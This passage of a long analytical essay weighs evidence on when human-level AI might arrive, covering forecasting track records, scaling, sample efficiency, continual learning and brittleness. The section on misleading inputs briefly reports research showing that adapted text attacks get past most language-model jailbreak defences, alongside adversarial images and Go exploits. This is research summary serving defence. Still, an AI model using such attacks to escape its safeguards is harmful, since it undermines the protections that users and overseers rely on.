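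Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said a robot would not put away the dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to, as in "The sofa didn't fit through the door because it was too wide." Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80% or 90%. A few months later the score jumped to about 70%. The prediction still held, but probably by a much smaller margin than the panellist had expected. Yudkowsky argued that if experts struggle to say what will be impossible in two years, they cannot know what will be impossible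 in ten.

The reaction to the Riemann proof supports him, since Yudkowsky took it as a warning sign and Yates as news about mathematics. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

But signs can be informative without settling the argument. AI research gives forecasters some evidence to work with, because computing power, investment and test scores all change in ways that anyone can follow. If human-level AI instead had a one-in-twenty chance of arriving each year, whatever had happened before, the expected wait would still be twenty years on the eve of arrival, and forecasters could fail to see it coming without having made a mistake. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards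 earlier dates over five years. So people did respond to the signs, though they did not come to agree about what the signs meant.

### What more computing might supply

Yudkowsky's argument mainly concerns the sceptics' claim that the missing ideas will take a long time to find. Other writers have attacked the claim that more scaling won't supply the missing ability. One of them, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, drew on seventy years of AI research to argue in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use ever more computing power far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge.

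Over a research project lasting two or three years, the computing power available hardly changes, so the surest way to improve a program is to put expert knowledge into it. But computing power that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, so a method that can use the increase overtakes one that depends on its designers' knowledge.

Sutton gives four examples:

- **Chess:** the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
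- **Go:** the same thing happened about twenty years later, when search was combined with learning from games that a program played against itself.
- **Speech recognition:** in a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
- **Vision:** researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, and networks that learn what to look for have replaced them.

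Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, chiefly search and learning, and leave the discoveries to the machine. This counts against both Marcus's expectation that designers will have to add symbolic rules and the argument that machines won't have common sense because nobody knows how to program it.

But the lesson covers only problems on which general methods have already won. In each of Sutton's examples, success is easy to recognise, since a game has a winner and a transcript is right or wrong. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing power and general methods keep winning and asks which problems they can and cannot solve. We also can't use the lesson to predict when general methods will succeed on a new problem. Computers beat the best Go players two decades after they beat the best chess players, and in both games someone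 first had to find a method that could turn extra computing into better play. If continual learning needs such a method, Sutton's history suggests that the method will be general, but we can't infer from that history whether anyone will find it by 2030.

The scaling hypothesis goes further, since it implies that researchers may already have the method. The independent writer Gwern set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3. In its strong form, once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, each component of a mind can be scaled up, but researchers still have to invent the components one by one.

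Gwern argues that networks learn the easiest solution that fits their training data. A network learning addition can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general rule would take up, so with few examples memorising is easier. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below a thousand, and a network that has to get them all right will eventually learn the rule because it takes less space than the list. Marcus trained his small networks of 1997 only on even numbers, so they were never under this pressure to learn a general rule. On Gwern's view, they needed more varied data, not a different kind of machine.

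Predicting text may create the same pressure towards reasoning. Researchers measure prediction error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a coin toss. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits per character. Knowing which letters are common reduces it to about 5, and learning words and grammar reduces it to about 2. People average about 0.7. Late in training, important mistakes add very little to the average error. Suppose a sentence of 70 characters says that Janelle ate ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that gives "he" and "she" equal odds adds one bit of error, which is only 0.014 bits per character. Confusing the living with the dead, or expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer, adds even less on average because the occasion seldom arises. Gwern concluded that the last small improvements are the ones that require something like understanding.

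If so, a curve that has almost flattened may still conceal large gains in ability. It may equally conceal none, and Gwern listed several ways in which the hypothesis could fail:

- The training might need more text than exists.
- The models might have to be impossibly large.
- The design might be unable to represent abstractions.
- Networks might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

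GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that these fears were mostly unfounded. It had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and had learned to pick up tasks from its prompt without anyone designing it to. Gwern calculated that using a thousand times as much computation would reduce GPT-3's prediction error from 1.73 to 1.24. Asked what such a model could do, Gwern answered "I don't know", and when asked whether anyone knew, "Not that I know of." So although the hypothesis predicts a model's error well, it hardly predicts the model's abilities, which the date of human-level AI depends on.

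Its record since then is mixed on the abilities that sceptics call missing. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) predicted that the largest image models would stop being fooled by slightly altered pictures and that continual learning would "just happen" once networks kept training while in use. In notes added in 2025, Gwern marked the first prediction "not yet proven". Gwern thought that research still strongly supported the second, but that nobody was using continual learning in practice. The essay also suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump, which was a good guess.

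Critics have also had trouble predicting particular failures. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was the leading model, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It said they would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. Models have since made a proof of the Riemann hypothesis possible, although methods other than increasing size, including reinforcement learning, contributed to those models.

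*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a more principled reason to doubt scaling. Suppose that in two towns, people who take a certain vitamin are healthier than people who don't. In one town the vitamin works, while in the other it has no effect and healthy people are just more likely to buy it. The two towns' health records could be identical, even though handing out the vitamin would help only in the first. A network of any size that learned from the records alone would have to predict the same effect in both towns. This limit is an established result about cause and effect, and Thomas infers from it that progress towards AGI depends more on better theory than on data or scale.

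The result limits what can be learned from passive observation, but today's systems learn from more than that. Their training text includes reports of experiments in which researchers gave people the vitamin, and in reinforcement learning a system acts and receives a score for the outcome. Thomas also objects that training only adjusts weights within a range of possibilities that engineers fixed when they designed the network, whereas a general intelligence could extend that range. Even if he is right that this requires a new theory, we can't infer from his argument how long the theory will take to develop.

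A correct judgement that something is too hard can also mislead about timing. Gwern quotes the physicist Edward Teller, who remembered Niels Bohr saying at a meeting in March 1939 that nobody could separate the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. Years later, Bohr visited Los Alamos and told Teller that he had been right, because the Americans had done just that. Bohr had estimated the difficulty well but hadn't foreseen how much effort a government would put into it.

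### How much a limit or a success should count

A limit may be evidence that human-level AI is far away, even if it doesn't prove it. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is, and an example with invented figures shows what its strength depends on.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Human-level AI arrives within ten years in 300 of them and later or never in the other 700, so the probability of a near arrival starts at 30%. Now suppose we learn that today's systems cannot do some important thing. If arrival were far off, we would almost certainly see this limit today, say in 98% of cases, or 686 futures. We would probably see it even if arrival were near, because researchers would still have up to ten years to remove it. If that chance is 80%, the limit appears in 240 of the near futures. Arrival is therefore near in 240 of the 926 futures where the limit appears,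 which lowers the probability from 30% to about 26%.

Suppose instead that we would see this limit in only 20% of the near futures, because most systems within ten years of human level would already have overcome it. With the other figures unchanged, 60 of the 746 remaining futures are near, and the probability drops to 8%. A success raises the probability. If we would expect it in 90% of the near futures and 50% of the far ones, 270 of the 620 remaining futures are near, or 44%.

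| What we observe (all figures invented) | Chance of seeing it if arrival is near | Chance of seeing it if arrival is far | New probability of near arrival, up or down from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit that could last almost until arrival | 80% | 98% | 26% |
| A limit that should already have vanished | 20% | 98% | 8% |
| An impressive success | 90% | 50% | 44% |

The systems fail equally badly in both rows about limits. The rows differ only in what we would expect to see if human-level AI were near. A limit is strong evidence that human-level AI is far away only if we would otherwise expect the limit to be gone by now. Showing that the limit is serious, or that human-level AI would have to overcome it, doesn't establish this. The Wrights' 1901 glider had a serious fault that any successful aeroplane would have to overcome, and they succeeded two years later.

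The choice between 80% and 20% depends on how we think AI develops. Someone who expects abilities to improve gradually and together would choose 20%, because they would expect a system ten years from human level to show at least the beginnings of continual learning. They would choose 80% if they thought a single idea could supply that ability within a year. People can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same chatbot forgetting an instruction. A limit that is only weak evidence against human-level AI arriving within ten years may also be strong evidence against it arriving within ten months, because researchers would have little time to remove the limit.

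Sceptics can reply that there are many limits. Three independent limits of the weaker kind would lower the probability from 30% to about 19%, but limits often aren't independent. If an AI assistant forgets its user's preferences, repeats yesterday's mistake and never gets to know the firm it works for, these are all the same problem, and a single discovery might solve it. Likewise, ten successful test results that rest on one skill are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

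### Chess in 1997 and Go in 2016

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it passed a milestone that some people had expected to mean progress towards general intelligence. Someone who thought chess required such intelligence might have given a computer champion a 95% chance if human-level AI was near and 10% if it was far. If that person had started with a 30% probability that human-level AI was near, they would have raised it to 80% after the match, but human-level AI did not follow within ten years.

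The 10% was too low. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, and cheaper computing would have made this possible whether or not anyone was close to general intelligence. With a more realistic 90%, the victory raises the probability only from 30% to 31%. Yudkowsky similarly said that people learned something about AI in 1997, but mostly that chess was easier than they had thought.

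He also argued that we should expect this kind of surprise, because nobody knows exactly how much intelligence a task requires. Estimates are too high for some tasks and too low for others, so the first impressive task a machine masters will tend to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. Early successes therefore look more significant than they are, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most.

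Understanding how a machine succeeded, though, isn't enough reason to dismiss its success. Kasparov said he sensed an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while its engineers saw only a search program. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whom Gwern quotes, expected this pattern to recur, with the engineers who know a machine best being the last to credit it with a mind. Any successful AI will consist of steps that are not intelligent in themselves. How much a success shows about the distance to human-level AI depends on whether the same steps work on other problems, and Deep Blue's program could only play chess.

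AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 was better evidence in this respect. The system had learned much of its skill, and DeepMind soon applied a simpler version of the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Yudkowsky concluded that existing techniques were likely to be more general than he had expected. But he declined to treat the match as a sign that AGI would arrive within ten years. He wrote that we could know that only if we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI and counted how often AGI followed a victory at Go. By March 2026, ten years after the match, learning methods had spread to many other problems, but human-level AI in the broad sense had not arrived.

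### Objections and replies

Critics can object that Yudkowsky's examples are selective. We remember Wilbur Wright's pessimistic remark from 1901 because he flew in 1903, while similar remarks by inventors who failed are forgotten. Nuclear fusion is a counterexample. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Some seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies a power grid.

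The objection undermines the claim that inventions usually arrive soon after experts call them distant, because supporting that claim would require listing all the technologies that experts have called fifty years away and counting how many came within five. But two cases are enough to show that success can be imminent even when experts are pessimistic. Fusion also gives the sceptics little help, since it shows that experts can be too optimistic about dates as well. This adds to Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that even the people closest to the work can predict when a breakthrough will come. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders are as close to the work as Fermi was, but so were the fusion scientists, and company leaders have a commercial reason to sound hopeful.

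Another objection, which is largely correct, is that ignorance supports no date at all. If nobody knows the distance, the agnostic has no more right to a 30% chance of arrival within ten years than the sceptic has to 3%. If we express ignorance by treating every year of the next hundred as equally likely, the next ten years get a 10% chance. If we instead treat a wait of one to ten years as equally likely as a wait of ten to a hundred, they get 50%, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to prefer either assumption.

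The agnostic has to rely on partial knowledge instead. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing, the scale of investment and the regularity of scaling laws are informative about what is coming, but they add that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to check how good its methods are. Such knowledge can make it hard to defend a 0.1% or 99% chance of human-level AI in the next ten years, but it can't show that 30% is a better estimate than 20%.

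The most serious objection is that the argument could excuse any failure. If the Wrights' glider performed badly two years before they flew, then someone who believes human-level AI is near can dismiss every weakness of today's AI as typical of the period just before success. The reply is that anyone who counts a success as evidence that human-level AI is near must also count its absence as evidence against that. In the invented example, a success that we would expect in 90% of near futures and 50% of far ones raises the probability that human-level AI is near from 30% to 44%. If we look for that success and don't find it, only 30 near futures and 350 far ones remain, and the probability falls to 8%.

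In practice people escape this rule by deciding what they expected only after they see the result. Writing the expectation down first prevents this. Gwern challenged sceptics to do so in 2020: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" Sarma and colleagues suggest that long timelines would need revising if AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Optimists should also name an ability that AI must have by a stated year for them to keep believing that human-level AI is near.

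## How much data machines need compared with people

Deep learning's need for data is the easiest to measure of the limits that sceptics cite, and it was the first of the ten concerns Marcus listed in 2018. Sceptics claim that a method needing so many examples isn't learning as people do, and that it will fail wherever examples are scarce. Sample efficiency is the technical term for how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

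Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which takes the figures from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. In April 2024 Meta announced that it had trained its language model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word pieces that such models read. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so Llama 3's training text contained more than 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times the upper figure of 100 million for a 13-year-old.

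The ratio compares learners with different abilities, since Llama 3 can write programs and explain tax law, which few 13-year-olds can do. A fair test of sample efficiency compares how skilled a person and a machine become with the same amount of data, or how much data each needs to reach the same skill.

### Equal practice

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Lake, Ullman and colleagues, compares how much practice people and a neural network needed at Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to gather blocks for an igloo before the cold sets in. DeepMind's network scored less than 10% of what a professional games tester did, although it had played for about 924 hours and the tester had practised for about two. An improved version eventually reached 96% of the tester's score, but it had reached only 44% after 200 hours, and after five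 hours it was playing about as well as a program that pressed buttons at random. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, Lake and his colleagues themselves matched the tester within 15 to 20 minutes.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" points out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score. DeepMind's network would have had to train again, because it had learned which actions earned points and little else it could use for a new goal.

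Other researchers then tested programs that had about as much practice as the human player. The Atari 100k benchmark limits a program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human tester's score on the median game. It learned to predict the results of its actions and planned by searching through those predictions, so it got more out of each hour of real play. Better methods had closed a gap of nearly 500 to one on the typical game within about four years of Lake's paper. But on Frostbite itself EfficientZero scored only about 300 points, against about 4,300 for the tester. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the tester already knew what ice and animals were, while the program started from random weights.

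BabyLM applies the same idea to language. In this annual competition, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Just over half the text that the organisers supplied in the first year was speech, and the rest included children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the house are missing" and "The keys to the house is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

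The first winner got 85% of the pairs right after training on 100 million words. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times as much text, got 84%. However, Warstadt and colleagues report that the winner went through its text more than 450 times, so it processed about 45 billion words in total. They defend the repetition by arguing that people also replay their memories. The organisers have since limited teams to ten passes. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that scores rose with the computing power teams used, even though the amount of text was fixed.

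In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the best models from the first three contests and related experiments. The best BLiMP scores were 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. Those models learned partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The best model that only predicted the next word, as most chatbots do, scored 75%.

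Small models do worse on constructions that children rarely hear but master anyway. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English-speaking child moves the second "is" to the front, although the first is nearer. Bazin and colleagues found that small models barely beat chance at forming questions, and that increasing the text from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. A network can therefore learn most everyday grammar, though not the harder rules, from as many words as a child hears. Even then, it has to read the same sentences many times. Wilcox (2025) concludes that the first contest's models learned robust generalisations, but not in a plausibly human way.

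In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match about 37,500 transcribed utterances to what the camera was recording at the time. When it had to choose which of four pictures showed a named object, such as a ball, it was right 62% of the time. OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, was right 67% of the time. On pictures of objects from outside the child's recordings, their network was right only 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had linked common words to familiar scenes from very little data, but it generalised poorly.

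### When text runs short

If 100 million words can teach so much grammar, developers might seem to be wasting most of their 15 trillion tokens. A scaling law with separate terms for the size of the network and the amount of data shows what the rest is for. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

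Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The first number is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The other terms are the errors added by having too small a network and too little text. For Chinchilla, their model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, these are about 0.08 and 0.16, and the total error is about 1.94. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have an error of 1.85, because only more data can reduce the last term. The exponent on *D* is so small that halving that term takes about twelve times as much text. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, include such "diminishing returns on data scaling" among the limits they think the pursuit of general AI is running into.

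The computing needed for training grows roughly with *N* times *D*, and the two exponents are similar. A developer with four times as much computing power therefore gets the best results by doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computing used for pre-training grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by only 3%.

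In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. They revised the estimate in 2024, partly because filtered web pages had turned out to work well and developers could reuse text. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. That stock is 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, so if the amount used doubles every year, developers would reach the limit in a little over four years, or roughly 2028. Alibaba's Qwen3 used about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them written by other models.

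The period given in that forecast has now begun. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) still described the shortage as likely to come. Most leading companies don't publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has reached the limit.

The simplest way to get more from limited text is to train on it again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites 2023 research which found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes faded quickly. After too many passes, a network begins to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting other text.

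Kim and colleagues looked for ways to postpone this when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens, about as much as a teenager has heard. The standard method's lowest error was 3.75. They first strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that only patterns the data repeatedly support remain. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, since each network learns somewhat different patterns. They extrapolated that unlimited networks of unlimited size would lower the error to 3.17, and that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. The best combination they actually trained, five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text.

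*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which another model rewrote each document up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rewrites worked as well as having 1.48 times as much text, and a version that inserted explanations between the parts of each document worked as well as having 1.80 times as much. The explanations came from a Llama model trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the saving may come from that model's training data. The researchers think most of the saving would remain without this help, but they haven't tested this by training a generator from scratch.

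Xu and colleagues found that the scaling law breaks down when developers repeat text. According to the formula, having less text harms small and large networks equally, but in the team's experiments, on networks with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, it harmed the larger ones more. If this holds at full scale, the shortage of text will hurt companies with the largest networks most.

These methods reduce the text needed by a factor of 1.5 to 5, which is useful to a developer but small compared with a ratio of 150,000 to one. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a ratio of 15,000 to one. When Kim and colleagues trained networks from scratch, they used at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a leading model uses.

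### Is the comparison unfair to machines?

A company trains a language model once and then uses it for thousands of tasks. Spread over 10,000 tasks, 15 trillion training tokens comes to 1.5 billion per task. That is still 15 times what a child hears in total, and the child learns to do many things too. Reuse is a stronger argument about cost, because a company can copy a trained network for almost nothing, while every new accountant has to go to school. If 100 million people use a model, its training text comes to 150,000 tokens per person, about the length of a novel, but copying the model spreads only the skills it already has.

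Defenders of deep learning point out that a model can pick up a new skill from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Given "otter: mammal, trout: fish, heron:", a language model continues with "bird", even without being told to classify animals. It can do this because its training text is full of lists, tables and worked exercises, which a network predicts better if it can infer the pattern from the first few entries. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers typically gave GPT-3 between ten and a hundred examples.

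In 2024 Google tested its model Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. The prompt contained a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. With these, Gemini translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of such prompts came from the translated examples and almost none from the grammatical explanations, which a human student would presumably have used.

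In-context learning shows that deep learning doesn't need thousands of examples for every new task. It doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for the original training, but the human student of Kalamang also had years of earlier learning to draw on. The main weakness of in-context learning is that the model loses what it has learned when the prompt is gone.

Another reply is that evolution did much of a person's learning in advance. A zebra foal can run soon after birth, without practising on millions of examples. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which at two bits each is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has no known function. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds about one bit for every 17,000 of them. In *A critique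 of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that because the genome cannot specify these connections one by one, it must specify rules for wiring the brain.

So evolution cannot have given children anything like the stored knowledge of a pre-trained network. It could have given them a few instincts and a very good method of learning, because a method can be short and still be extremely hard to find. This reply concedes much of what the sceptics say, because if children learn from less data thanks to a better inborn method, then deep learning lacks such a method. The genome's small size shows that a description of the method could fit on an old memory stick, but it doesn't indicate how long people would need to find one.

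Children also take in far more than words. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received some 115 terabytes, roughly twice the size of Llama 3's training text. Much of this is repetition, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. Seeing may explain how a toddler knows what a falling cup will do, but it explains much less about how the toddler learns grammar from so few sentences. In the second BabyLM contest, no model trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

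Machines don't have to learn as efficiently as people if they can have more experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Someone who played five games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000. AlphaGo Zero could learn from so many games because a computer could generate them, but nobody can repeat a company merger millions of times to see which approach works.

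### Learning on the job

Much of the experience that people rely on at work is of this scarce kind, which is why the data objection now focuses on continual learning. In June 2025 Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that language models were not replacing office workers mainly because they lacked this ability. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get them to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better in the first week, but would learn from corrections, notice what audiences liked and be much more useful after six months, while the model would still be at five out of ten.

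Patel compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No notes would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. Many AI products now keep notes about their users and add them to later prompts. This works for facts that fit into a sentence, such as the month a client closes its accounts, but less well for judgement, which people often can't put into words.

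The obvious alternative is to keep changing the weights, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. For example, the taxi network from the first section has a single weight, which settled at 3. If it then trains only on trips in a city that charges 2 euros per kilometre, the weight moves to 2 and the network underestimates every fare in the first city. A large network has more weights, but each one still contributes to many abilities. Mixing old examples into the new training prevents most of the damage, but requires storing and rereading them. A single user may also provide only a few dozen corrections a week, which is very little for a method that usually learns from millions of examples.

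Researchers have since made progress on parts of the problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and measured how much its score on older general-knowledge questions fell. After ordinary retraining, it fell by 89%. They then gave the model a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots used far more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its score on the older questions fell by only 11%.

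In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Without access to the passage, it then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33% when it had trained on the passage alone. It still tended to forget earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

The software company Cursor has gone furthest in everyday use. In September 2025 it reported retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But Cursor had over 400 million requests a day to learn from, and the model improved for everybody at one narrow skill. Patel was asking for a system that could learn one firm's way of working from a few months of corrections, and none of these systems did that.

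Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any office work. He also pointed out that solving the problem could have a sudden effect, because copies of one AI could work in thousands of firms and share what each had learned. The AI could then gain more experience in a month than any person does in a career, and so improve faster than people even if it learned less from each hour of work.

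### A barrier or an expense

Because copies of an AI can share experience, poor sample efficiency is mainly a matter of cost in common jobs. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of practice to become good at a job and an AI needs 500 times as much, or 500,000 hours, which is about the ratio in Lake's Atari comparison. In bookkeeping, 10,000 copies could collect these in 50 hours each if clients let the AI learn from their accounts. In a profession with only forty practitioners, who together work about 80,000 hours a year, collecting that much experience would take more than six years, even if they recorded everything they did. Poor sample efficiency would then keep the AI from becoming good at the job until someone improved the method, built a realistic simulation or found that skills from other jobs carried over.

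Most people work in jobs that many others also do, so an AI that learns very inefficiently could still meet the loose remote-work definition of human-level AI, though not Greenblatt's or Chollet's stricter ones.

Even under the strict definitions, machines' greater need for data is weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. On the median Atari game, the gap with people disappeared within a few years once researchers aimed for systems that could learn from two hours of play. In language, methods for scarce data have so far reduced the amount needed by only a factor of a few, but developers had little reason to look for larger reductions while they could still add more text.

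## Whether systems that fail on unfamiliar cases can become general

A system that needs millions of examples could still become general if its skills carried over to cases that the examples didn't cover. Sceptics doubt that they do, and their main evidence is brittleness, which means failing on inputs that differ from the training data in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. The word covers four separate weaknesses, and an AI system that reads invoices for a firm could have any of them:

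- Someone misleads it on purpose. A fraudster adds faint dots to an invoice, and the system reads 100 euros as 900.
- The cases change, which researchers call distribution shift. A new supplier prints the total at the top of the page, and the system, trained on invoices with the total at the bottom, picks the wrong number.
- It can't combine things that it can do separately. It handles refunds and foreign currencies, but not a refund in a foreign currency.
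- Its answer depends on the wording. It gives the right tax when a clerk asks how much the firm paid, and a wrong one when the clerk asks what the tax came to.

The firm can deal with the new supplier by adding some of the supplier's invoices to the training data. The fraudster is harder to deal with because he can change his method after each fix.

### Inputs designed to mislead

The best-known picture made to fool a neural network comes from the 2014 paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. They started with a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 58% confidence. After they changed each pixel too slightly for a person to notice, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

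Researchers got a network to label a picture "gibbon" by reversing the training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the error. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, so if changing each one adds only 0.0001 to the network's score for "gibbon", together the changes add 15. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 essay on the Keras blog, Chollet took the picture as evidence of a deep difference between what networks compute and how people see.

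Researchers have reduced this weakness but not removed it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled 74% of deliberately altered small pictures, a record at the time. Ordinary networks correctly label nearly all such pictures when they are unaltered. Text can similarly trick language models into breaking their rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

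Games show the problem most clearly because we know how strong the program is. KataGo plays Go better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games. Amateurs could beat this second program, but it had learned to steer the game into a rare kind of position in which KataGo rated its own endangered stones as safe until it was too late to save them. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

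We learn more from the attempts to repair KataGo than from its defeat. Its developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers that beat the repaired program in 91% of games. A version that had gone through many rounds of attack and repair lost 81% of its games, and one built on a different kind of network lost 78%. The extra examples had protected KataGo against particular attacks, but it still lacked the general idea, which beginners learn in their first week, that a surrounded group of stones can die.

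### New photographs of familiar things

Networks can fail even when nobody is trying to fool them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. These were slightly harder for the networks, but not for the five trained volunteers Shankar and colleagues tested a year later, who were equally accurate on both sets.

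Networks have since become much better at coping with such shifts. OpenAI's CLIP and an older network both labelled 76% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly, but on sketches of the same things CLIP got 60% right and the older network 25%. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) traced the improvement mainly to the variety of CLIP's training pictures, which presumably included many more sketches. The improvement helps anyone who needs sketches labelled, but it leaves open what CLIP would do with a style of picture that its 400 million training examples didn't include. The same question applies to self-driving cars in rare road situations.

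### Familiar parts in new arrangements

Language models are trained on nearly everything people have published, so tests of how they handle new cases often use familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement. Belova and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that ordinary training alone rarely produces the ability to recombine parts. This ability improves when the training data cover the parts and many ways of combining them, and this variety can matter more than scale.

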